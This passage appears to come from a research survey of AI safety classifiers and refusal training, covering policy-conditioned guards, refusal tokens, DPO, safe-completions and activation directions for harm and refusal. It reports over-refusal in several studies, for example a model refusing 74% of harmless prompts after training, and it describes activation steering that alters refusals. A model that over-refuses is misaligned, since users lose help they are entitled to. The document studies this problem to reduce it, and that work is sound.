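| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL and GPT-5.4 have similar F1 scores, but GuardReasoner-VL's shift score is far below chance, so it must usually have given the same verdict under both policies.

PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own classifier, trains on matched pairs of this kind with an additional loss:

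max(0, m − [s(unsafe | blocking policy) − s(unsafe | permitting policy)])

Here s is the classifier's score for "unsafe" and m is a margin. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.6 under the permitting one, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero only when the scores are at least 1 apart, so the classifier has to respond to the policy. When Song and colleagues removed this term and kept the other training losses, the 7-billion-parameter version's mean F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, below the 72.9 it had before training on the matched pairs. Examples with changed labels are evidently not always enough, and the classifier may need a loss that directly compares the examples in each pair.

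PolicyShiftGuard's F1 fell from 86.8 on familiar policies to 67.0 on 12 policies held out of training, while its shift score fell only from 73.8 to 70.4. F1 dropped this much even though the held-out policies set new boundaries within the same seven risk categories, which is closer to redefining a listed harm than to adding an unlisted one.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how a classifier trained on only one policy performs under others. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, labels about 120 images under five policies, from level 1, which permits everything, to level 5, which forbids even a picture of a kiss. They trained each copy of a Qwen2.5 vision model at a single level and tested it at all five, measuring accuracy at level 1 and F1 at the others.

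| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Level 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Level 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The researchers conclude that existing methods cannot generalise across policies. The most dramatic row, for training at level 1, is weak evidence for this because every image is safe at that level. The model had no training examples labelled "unsafe" and learned to answer "safe" every time. The level 4 row is more informative, because training there lowered F1 by 12 points at level 5, where the model had to be stricter. Training at level 5 reduced scores little at other levels, and with so few images, differences of two or three points could be chance.

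Training on a fixed policy can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, which it needs to apply a new rule. QwenGuard-7B is an image classifier trained this way. When Piao and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the number of oncoming cars, it replied with a safety assessment of the street. It scored 12.1 on BLINK, a general test of visual understanding, while a model trained on the same data with reinforcement learning scored 53.6. The training method may therefore matter as much as the choice of policies.

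### Giving an existing classifier a new taxonomy

Many operators will want to keep their existing classifier and add new categories to its prompt. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this at Bloomberg in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*. Their taxonomy includes market abuse, disclosure of confidential information and partiality in financial advice. Testers attacked several financial question-answering systems and produced 10,400 requests, of which 5,898 were unsafe under the taxonomy. The researchers ran four classifiers on these requests, first with each developer's own categories and then with a prompt expanded to cover the financial ones. They measured false positives separately on 649 ordinary business questions.

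| Classifier | Recall, original prompt | Recall, expanded prompt | False positives, original prompt | False positives, expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

ShieldGemma gained the most recall. It caught 73% of the requests that called for partial financial advice, such as whether to buy a particular fund, up from almost none with its original prompt. But it also began to flag a third of the ordinary questions. A bank could not use it in this state, because bank staff ask legitimate questions about investments all day. AEGIS gained less recall with an acceptable increase in false positives, and the first Llama Guard got worse.

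When a classifier also had to name the correct category, F1 was zero or near zero in most categories. This measure understates how well the classifiers would block harmful requests. With the expanded prompt, Llama Guard 3 flagged 43% of the requests involving financial misconduct, though often under a different category.

The three newer classifiers also did poorly on a category in the Bloomberg taxonomy that covers violence, illegal weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, which their developers had already trained them to detect. Their F1 scores on it were between 0.34 and 0.58, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on their developers' own tests. Definitions differ somewhat between the lists, but Gehrmann and colleagues do not think this explains most of the drop. The unfamiliar setting probably contributed to the failures on the new categories as well. None of the four classifiers had been trained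 on thousands of different rules, as DynaGuard was, so the study shows the limits of editing a prompt. A classifier built for changing rules might do better.

The AEGIS2.0 project tested two ways to make a classifier more adaptable. The first was to add nine finer categories to the 12 core ones in the prompt template, which raised mean F1 on four tests from 78.7 to 80.3. Most of the gain came from responses in XSTest, where F1 rose from 78.9 to 84.7, while F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset fell from 78.9 to 75.9. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the improvement to risks such as phishing and malware, which the core list did not cover, so it probably came from covering more risks rather than from dividing the existing categories more finely.

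The second was to mix in a dataset of 1,080 conversations in which a chatbot has instructions about what it may discuss and some of the user's messages go off topic. A classifier that learns to spot these messages learns to apply a written rule, much as DynaGuard does. Ghosh and colleagues then tested their classifier on machine-written prompts for four categories that they had left out of the training policy and described only when the classifier was in use.

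| New category | F1, safety data only | F1, topic data added |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Legal advice | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| Medical advice | 89.5 | 94.1 |
| Unsuitable image requests | 69.9 | 77.2 |

All four scores rose, but some of the gain may have come from the extra training data that the added conversations provided. The categories were also not entirely new, since AEGIS2.0 already has categories for unauthorised advice and sexual content. The advice category could be why the classifier did so well on legal and medical advice even without the topic data.

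### Adding a category from a few examples

An operator who finds a harm hard to define can give the classifier examples of it. In-context learning does this by placing labelled examples in a language model's prompt, without changing the model's weights. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) used it to have Llama 3 classify texts as harmful or benign, counting toxic comments, spam and negative film reviews as harmful.

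One experiment simulated a new category by removing all the toxic comments from the examples in the prompt. The model still blocked more than 98% of toxic comments once the prompt had enough examples of the other kinds. Adding a single toxic example made the results more stable, and adding a definition of toxicity helped mainly when the prompt had fewer than 16 other examples.

Although this harm was unlisted, the model needed only to recognise a well-known one, because Llama 3 had surely seen toxic language in its original training and the prompt asked whether each text was harmful. The 98% figure also counts only toxic comments, so it doesn't measure false positives. In a related experiment, prompts that combined all three kinds of harm produced many more false positives than prompts for one kind, so some of the recall may reflect a greater tendency to flag any text.

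One comparison in the study varied only how detailed the description was. With the same model and 192 examples, a prompt that defined harmful and benign text and listed their subcategories had an F1 of 93.4, compared with 91.8 for a prompt that only named the two classes. The detailed prompt reduced false positives and kept recall about the same. Subcategories can therefore help a classifier when it is used, even if it was never trained on them as labels. However, the harms in this comparison were already represented in the examples.

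Allowing a category was harder than blocking one. The researchers relabelled toxic comments as benign, as a user who doesn't mind insults might. One or two relabelled examples were enough when the prompt contained little else. As they added more spam and negative reviews marked "harmful", the model increasingly went back to blocking toxic comments. With 128 other examples in the prompt, a success rate of about 99% required eight relabelled examples and an explicit statement that toxic text was acceptable. The image classifiers on PolicyShiftBench may have had similar difficulty setting aside what they already associated with danger.

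Adding more examples to the prompt does not always help. Zhang and colleagues also tried to block altered copies of one text. For heavily altered negative reviews, the success rate was 85% with neither the original nor any altered copy in the prompt, and over 99% with the original and one altered copy. For spam, adding four altered copies lowered the success rate to below 90%, perhaps because the copies had little in common with each other.

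*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit for images. The researchers gave their classifier a written definition and four text examples for each of eight new categories (alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults). The classifier needed no new images, which is useful because harmful ones are difficult to collect. The 8-billion-parameter version performed about as well as general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and far better than two other specialised classifiers. Its performance peaked at four examples and declined when the prompt contained too many. The 2-billion-parameter version kept assigning images to the categories it had learned in training, regardless of the new definitions.

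Some of the eight categories were not very new. SafeVision's training data had a category for weapons and substance abuse, which is close to guns and cocaine, and another for disasters and emergencies, which probably included fires. Gambling and cults are more convincing tests. Xu and colleagues credit the result partly to their training data, which included six different questions about each image to keep the model from learning only one task.

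### Described and undescribed harms

Papers on policy-conditioned classifiers often call a harm category "unseen" whether or not the prompt defines it. A classifier given a definition of gambling has to decide whether a text matches that definition. If the prompt has no definition, the classifier has to infer that the operator would want to block gambling. This is harder, and a good score with definitions is little evidence that a classifier will do well without them.

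Training a classifier to follow rules closely may make it worse at catching harms that no rule describes, a drawback shared by the first Llama Guard's varied prompts. For example, if the operator has no rule about gambling, a classifier that follows the rules faithfully will let a request about roulette through. *SingGuard* states that its classifier may label a risk safe if no active rule covers it, and its training data includes alarming texts labelled safe because an edited rule permits them.

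An operator could reduce this risk by ending the list with a broad rule, such as a ban on helping anyone injure, exploit or deceive other people. The classifier would then have to rely on its general knowledge of harm, as Llama 3 did with toxic comments. Hoover and colleagues used rules as broad as "Do not print harmful content" when they converted safety datasets to their format, but those datasets cover familiar harms. A broad rule also makes false positives more likely. For example, it might flag a mystery novelist or a poker coach because their work involves deception.

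A direct test would remove gambling from a policy-conditioned classifier's training data, then run the classifier with three prompts: one with a gambling rule, one without it, and one with a broad rule in its place. At a fixed false positive rate, the difference in recall between the first two would measure how much the gambling rule helps. The third would show how much of that gain an operator could get without anticipating gambling. Repeating the test with coarser and finer training rules would show whether detailed categories help a classifier apply new definitions, recognise harms that the prompt doesn't define, or both.

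Until someone runs such a test, the safest use of a policy-conditioned classifier is to shorten the time between noticing a harm and blocking it. The operator still needs another way to notice the harm, such as user reports or regular reviews of requests the classifier allowed.

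## Harm categories in refusal training

A safety classifier can learn to name a harm because its output includes a harm category. Refusal training teaches a language model to write a reply, and refusals seldom mention a category. The loss is usually the cross-entropy of each token in the reply, as it is for a classifier that generates its verdict as text. If every harmful request in the data has the reply "I can't help with that", the loss is the same whether the developer has sorted the requests into two categories or 300.

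The taxonomy still matters because developers use it to decide which requests to include and how many of each kind. Some also use a request's category to choose the rules another model follows when writing the training replies. A reply that gives a specific reason for refusing, such as that a brochure would mislead investors, also conveys some of the information in a fine-grained label.

### Refusal tokens

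Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a model to name the kind of refusal. They put an extra token at the start of every training reply. In the simplest version, one token marks refusals and another marks ordinary answers. The category version has five refusal tokens, one for each reason to refuse. The model learns to write the token first and then a matching reply, so an operator can treat the token's probability as a classifier score and set a cutoff for it.

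CoCoNot is a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out, grouped by five reasons for not doing so. Only one of the reasons, safety, concerns harm. The others cover incomplete requests, questions with no settled answer, requests that treat the model as a person, and tasks beyond the model's abilities.

The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 8B on the same conversations: one with no extra tokens, one with a single refusal token and one with the five category tokens. The data included about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 answers to acceptable requests that resemble the refused ones.

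| Refusal tokens in training | F1 for refusing | Harmful requests refused | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| One | 94.0 | 99.5% | 13.3% |
| Five, by category | 93.5 | 99.2% | 11.6% |

This is one of the few experiments that vary label detail while keeping the texts and the model the same. The single token accounts for the whole gain in F1. Replacing it with five tokens lowered F1 by half a point and prevented about six more false refusals among 379 acceptable requests. The harmful requests left little room for improvement, since the model already refused 99.2% of them without any token. Harm remained a single category, so the experiment doesn't show what effect subcategories of harm would have.

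The category tokens were more useful than the single token for adjusting the model after training. When Jain and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.1 for the two categories with the weakest results, refusals in those categories rose from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while false refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. The same cutoff on the single token raised false refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. But the researchers chose the category cutoffs using the test questions and then applied the same value to the single token, so the comparison favours the category tokens.

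Suppressing one category's token also reduced that kind of refusal, with little effect on the others. The exception was the category for requests that treat the model as a person. Many of these asked for stock tips, which the model could also refuse for safety reasons or because it lacked current information, so it often refused under a different token. Separate tokens for kinds of harm would probably have the same problem wherever the categories overlap. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) mentions later work that uses refusal-token training to create activation directions that correspond to refusal categories.

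### Choosing examples by category

Developers more often use categories to plan sampling. Training a model further on harmless tasks can weaken its refusals, and mixing in some safety examples limits the damage. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested whether a balanced sample of these examples works better than a random one. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483.

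To balance a sample, they had a language model label the pool by harm category and then drew equally from each category. For a second version, they drew only examples in which the reply refuses a harmful request, which left out harmless requests and safe replies to harmful requests that aren't refusals. The table gives the average harm score, from 0 (no harm) to 4, of the trained model's replies to harmful prompts. The score was 2.37 when the model was trained without any safety examples.

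| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced by category | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Balancing helped most with 150 examples. Interpolating between the random results suggests that 150 balanced examples did as well as about 180 random ones, and that 150 balanced refusals did as well as about 205 random examples. That reduction is worthwhile if people have to write the examples by hand. With 500 examples, balancing made a difference only when the sample was also limited to refusals.

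Missing categories may explain this pattern. If a category makes up 1% of the pool, a random sample of 150 has roughly a one-in-five chance of containing no examples from it. For a sample of 500, the chance is below 1%. Balancing guarantees that every category is included, but this matters less as samples grow, because large random samples usually include them all anyway.

The comparison supports covering every category, but the researchers left finer subcategories to future work. The main test used prompts from BeaverTails, whose taxonomy guided the balancing, so it measured performance on harms the taxonomy lists. Balancing also helped on a second benchmark, SALAD-Bench, where attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with 150 balanced examples and 27.4% with 150 randomly chosen ones.

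In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a small dataset for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and balanced it by source as well as category. They started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and had 40,961 left after removing duplicates. GPT-4o then assigned each request to one or more of eight categories. Each category had a written policy, which DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, followed when it wrote the reasoning and the reply. The category therefore influenced the training replies as well as the choice of requests.

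GPT-4o graded the results, and 2,368 examples got full marks on all three criteria. To reduce these to 1,000, the researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest discard score:

discard score = (share of data from its source) × (share of data in its category)

An example scores 0.06 if its source supplies 20% of the data and its category makes up 30%. The score is zero unless both shares are at least average, which protects examples from rare sources even when their category is common. This should keep the writing styles varied and make it harder for the model to associate harm with one dataset's style.

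Training on the 1,000 examples raised the average safety rate of five reasoning models by 40 points. When the researchers trained on 1,000 lower-graded examples instead, the safety rate was 11.9 points lower on the two models they tested. They did not report results for high-graded examples with unbalanced categories, so the contribution of the balancing is unknown.

### Rare categories in preference training

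Training data that nobody has balanced can leave some categories with very few examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured how models trained on such data behave in each category. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. It raises the probability of the safe reply relative to the unsafe one, and compares both with a reference copy of the model from before training. The loss for a request x with safe reply s and unsafe reply u is

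−ln σ(β [ln(π(s|x) / π_ref(s|x)) − ln(π(u|x) / π_ref(u|x))])

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference copy, σ is the sigmoid function and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the safe reply by 5 and lowers that of the unsafe one by 15. With β = 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(2), or 0.13. As in ordinary refusal training, the harm category does not appear in the loss.

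The researchers assembled 10,931 pairs from two public datasets. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. Their method, Staged-Competence, presents the pairs in order of difficulty. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's reply is closer in meaning to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training moves through three levels of difficulty, adds harder pairs gradually within each level, and updates the reference copy between levels.

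They then tested the models on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training and test prompts into categories, but only for the analysis. The table shows some of the categories, followed by the averages for all rare and all common categories.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses, standard DPO | Harmful responses, Staged-Competence |
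|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Fraud, deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All categories below 5% | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All other categories | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

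Under standard DPO, the models gave harmful responses almost twice as often in the rare categories as in the common ones. The shortage of training examples may be one reason, but the categories also differ in difficulty. Child sexual abuse had the smallest share of the training data and no harmful responses, probably because such requests are easy to recognise. Many requests for political campaign material, by contrast, look like ordinary writing tasks. Illegal activity had 12 times as many training prompts as adult sexual content, yet its rate of harmful responses was slightly higher. To measure the effect of scarcity, the researchers would have to vary the number of examples in one category and keep the rest of the data fixed.

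The method of Kumar and colleagues reduced harmful responses by nearly the same proportion in rare categories (75%) as in common ones (73%). They emphasise that it helped rare categories most, with a drop of 22.2 points compared with 12.1, but this is mainly because harmful responses were more frequent in those categories to begin with. The method seems to have made the models safer in rare and common categories alike, without using category labels.

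Every category had at least around 65 training pairs, so the study does not cover harms outside the listed categories. The models trained with the new method refused at most 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more prompts of every kind.

### Training on one category at a time

Training a model on a single kind of harm shows more directly how far refusals transfer to other kinds. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested this with a method that alters a model's internal activations on harmful text so that the model stops producing a usable answer. They split their training data into six categories, trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each, and attacked each copy with requests from all six.

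Each copy of the model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Copies trained on broad categories, such as harmful and illegal activities, also resisted attacks in other categories better than copies trained on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. In a similar test with Mistral 7B, the choice of training category made less difference, so how much resistance carries over to other categories depends partly on the model.

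The experiment varies the breadth of the training data, not the detail of the labels, because none of the copies learned to predict a category. The wider transfer may also reflect overlap between categories. A collection of requests about illegal activities probably includes some hacking and fraud, so training on it already covers some of the harms that the other categories test. The result supports collecting examples of many kinds of harm, but it does not show that sorting them more finely would help.

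*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which refusal training on harmful political prompts alone reduced unsafe behaviour on broader safety benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1% in the strongest configuration. But the same model refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before training. It had apparently learned to refuse almost anything that sounded sensitive, which makes the reduction less impressive as generalisation to harm categories absent from training.

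Jain and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. They trained a model to refuse only questions about events too recent for it to know about. The model then refused about 50% of other requests it should decline, up from about 40%, but it also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. When they included one answerable question about a dated event in the training data for every refusal, both increases disappeared. The apparent transfer to other categories had come from the same general tendency to refuse that caused the false refusals.

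Tests of refusal training therefore need to control for false refusals, just as tests of classifiers need a fixed false positive rate. This is harder with a language model, which usually has no cutoff to adjust. A refusal token would provide one, so researchers could compare two models at the same rate of false refusals.

### Reducing over-refusal

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones to the training data, paired with helpful answers. The table shows three studies that did this. They used different tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

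| Study | False refusals, before | False refusals, after | Safe or refused, before | Safe or refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STAR-1* | 31.1% | 21.9% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| *Safety for Whom?* | 32.9% | 4.2% | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Jain and colleagues | 31.8% | 18.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The last two columns give the share of responses judged safe for *STAR-1* and the share of harmful requests refused for the other two. In two of the three studies, this share fell by about four percentage points. Four more failures per 100 requests for insults would do little harm, but the same increase for requests about biological weapons could be unacceptable, so a developer should measure the change separately for each category.

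The harmless examples also have to resemble the harmful requests in the relevant category. *Safety for Whom?* used harmless prompts on the same political topic as the harmful ones, and tested on 1,539 harmful and 1,539 harmless prompts absent from training. For *STAR-1*, GPT-4o rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, and 915 of the rewrites passed a check. A detailed taxonomy makes such counterparts easier to write, as HaloGuard's developers argued for classifiers.

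Besides harm categories, the number of safety examples and the source of the helpful answers also affect over-refusal. Pham and colleagues found that false refusals increased as they added more safety examples, even when the sample was balanced. In *Safety for Whom?*, replacing answers from outside sources with checked answers in the model's own style reduced false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. A model trained on refusals in one style and helpful answers in another may learn to associate style with whether to refuse or answer, much as classifiers associate the styles of their source datasets with labels.

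### Judging the reply instead of the request

Refusal training requires a decision about each request, but some requests don't contain enough information to make one. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with two prompts that ask OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a substance used in fireworks. The model fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise and refused the slightly more suspicious one, although the information would have been equally dangerous in either case.

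OpenAI's alternative, safe-completions, trains the model to give as much help as it safely can. The first stage teaches it to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and receives a reward for each. The reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

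reward = helpfulness × safety

For the fireworks request, full instructions might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains where to find the manufacturer's safety data, without giving the dangerous figures, might score 0.6 and 1.0, giving a reward of 0.6. Training would favour this partial answer.

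The method still uses categories. Every safety-related prompt in training has one, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and the grader uses that category's policy to score safety. The policies now focus on the reply. Under the wrongdoing policy, the grader judges whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful action, for example by giving detailed steps or fixing a problem with a plan. A developer can apply this test to an unlisted crime, but only if the prompt is assigned to the wrongdoing category.

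Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained on safe-completions with one trained to refuse. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other data. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On clearly malicious requests, the two models were similarly safe overall, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on illicit behaviour. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

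Its failures also tended to be less serious. In the released models, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to biology prompts carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking is a newer and more capable model, so the training method may not account for all of that difference.

Judging the reply rather than the request could help with harms that the taxonomy doesn't list. A refusal-trained model that fails to recognise a new scam in a request will probably write the whole script, while a model trained to judge its own replies might still leave out the most deceptive parts. The experiments don't test this, because none of them left a harm category out of training.

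### Training on reasons

A developer can also teach a model why some replies are harmful. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

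The reasons for refusing could apply more widely than harm categories. For example, the objection to deceiving people about their chances covers rigged betting sites, which a rule against investment fraud would miss. Some expect fine-grained labels to help with unlisted harms in the same way, but reasons state the objection explicitly. Reasons might also reduce over-refusal, since the objection to fraud does not apply to helping a novelist write about it. However, a general reason leaves more to the model's judgment, and a user may be able to argue that it does not apply.

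Training a model to reason about a written policy lies somewhere between these approaches. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 this way, using a method called deliberative alignment, and safe-completions build on it. One model reads the policy for the request's category and writes out its reasoning before replying. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train a new model on the request, the reasoning and the reply, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. The new model learns to apply the rules to particular requests, but not necessarily why they exist.

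*STAR-1* uses a similar method and measures the effect of the reasoning by training the same models on the same requests and replies without it. The table gives average safety rates on four benchmarks.

| Model | Trained with reasoning | Trained without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, Qwen 1.5B | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning model, Qwen 7B | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Reasoning model, Llama 8B | 94.6% | 89.5% |
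| Chat model, Qwen 1.5B | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Chat model, Qwen 7B | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Chat model, Llama 8B | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The written reasoning helped all three reasoning models, especially the smallest, and made all three chat models slightly less safe. This suggests that much of the gain came from matching the format each model already used, since general lessons about harm should have helped the chat models too. The reasoning also refers to the rules for the request's category, and the benchmarks mostly contain familiar harms, so these results are weak evidence about whether reasons would help a model refuse unlisted harms.

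## How language models represent harm in general and each kind of harm

A classifier can catch an unlisted harm only if that harm has something in common with the harms in its training data. Researchers have looked for this similarity inside language models, the starting point for most safety classifiers. At every layer, a model computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token it reads. If requests for fraud, malware and hate speech all shift the activations the same way, a classifier that detects the shift could also catch a harm it has no examples of. If each kind of harm shifts them differently, the classifier needs examples of each.

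### Computing a harm direction

A model's activations at one layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a harm direction, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

If all the prompts concern fraud, v is the harm vector for fraud. If they cover every category, the result is a general harm vector, g. Computing g requires only safe-or-unsafe labels.

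The vector for one category usually overlaps with g. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, remove the overlap to leave a category remainder:

r_c = v_c − (v_c · ĝ) ĝ

Here v_c is the harm vector for category c, and ĝ is g scaled to a length of 1. The dot product v_c · ĝ measures how far v_c extends along the general harm direction g. The remainder r_c is perpendicular to g.

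Suppose a model had only two activations and its general harm vector was (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives ĝ = (0.6, 0.8). If harmless prompts about money average (1, 1) and fraudulent ones average (6, 6), the fraud vector is the difference, (5, 5).

| Category | Harm vector | Length along ĝ | Shared part | Remainder | Length of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | (5, 5) | 7 | (4.2, 5.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
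| Privacy violation | (0, 5) | 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | (−2.4, 1.8) | 3 |

In this example, the fraud vector is almost entirely general harm, while a large part of the privacy vector is specific to privacy.

A difference of means also picks up anything else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, such as their subject, length or tone. Park and colleagues therefore used closely matched pairs. In one pair, both prompts request a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for cannabis and the other for tomatoes. In another, one prompt is about how to claim someone else's tax refund with a stolen ID, and the other is about how to file for one's own.

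### Harmfulness and refusal

Earlier research found a refusal direction in language models. Adding it to a model's activations, a technique called steering, makes the model refuse harmless requests. This did not establish whether the direction represents harm or only the act of refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two separately.

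One study compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the prompt, after the formatting that follows the request. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the first position resembled those for other harmful requests, while its activations at the second resembled those for other requests it answered. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to answer or refuse.

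Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because the refusal direction makes refusal words more likely, and "No" may be one of them, so the answer could stay "No" even if the model's assessment of the request had changed.

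Harmfulness directions may vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent, according to a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them had a similar effect on how often a model refused. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. In one example from *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, researchers added the direction for harmful content while a model was refusing questions about itself. The model still refused, but in the wording it normally uses to decline harmful content.

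If refusals of different harms share much of their mechanism, a model that has learned to refuse fraud probably does not need to learn a new way to refuse gambling scams. If it fails to refuse one, its activations may not represent the scam as harmful, or may do so too weakly to trigger a refusal.

### How much different harms have in common

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 harm subcategories, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They then measured how much the probes' weight vectors had in common. In all but one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' combined squared length.

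The design of the experiment probably exaggerates this similarity. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, and all the probes used the same ten everyday instructions as harmless examples, so any peculiarity of those instructions would affect all 55 vectors. The words that most strongly triggered the probes also suggest that the vectors contain a lot of noise. Nine of the top ten words for weapons, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", were also in the top ten for data theft.

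On new datasets, the probes' combined accuracy averaged only 65%. Clusters of similar vectors did not match the taxonomy's broader categories. Shah and colleagues measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. The index never exceeded 0.072. The small number of prompts could also explain this result, so it does not show that the model fails to represent the categories.

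A model's information about harm is also spread over more than one direction. When the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, give a more controlled account of how a shared signal forms. They added one unrelated word to the end of each of 96 prompts, using 24 pairs of a harm word and a neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden". They measured how Qwen3.5-4B's activations differed between the two words in each pair.

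When an alarming word was added to a prompt, between 70% and 88% of the resulting change in the model's activations at that word was specific to the word. Just before the model began its answer, only 15% of the change was specific to the word, 30% was common to all the words and prompts, and most of the rest depended on the prompt. The model seems to process particular words first and convert them into a more general signal in later layers. A direction computed without a given word or prompt still matched the shift that word or prompt produced in 95% of cases. However, the added words were unrelated to what the prompts requested, so the shared signal responds at least partly to alarming vocabulary.

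Much of the relationship between harm categories forms before safety training. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues followed seven categories through 39 saved versions of the open model Olmo 3. Each category's similarity to the model's direction for general harm changed sharply in the first few thousand training steps, then stayed broadly stable. Violence and non-violent crime remained close to the general direction, and privacy remained the furthest from it. Instruction training moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction, but the categories did not merge.

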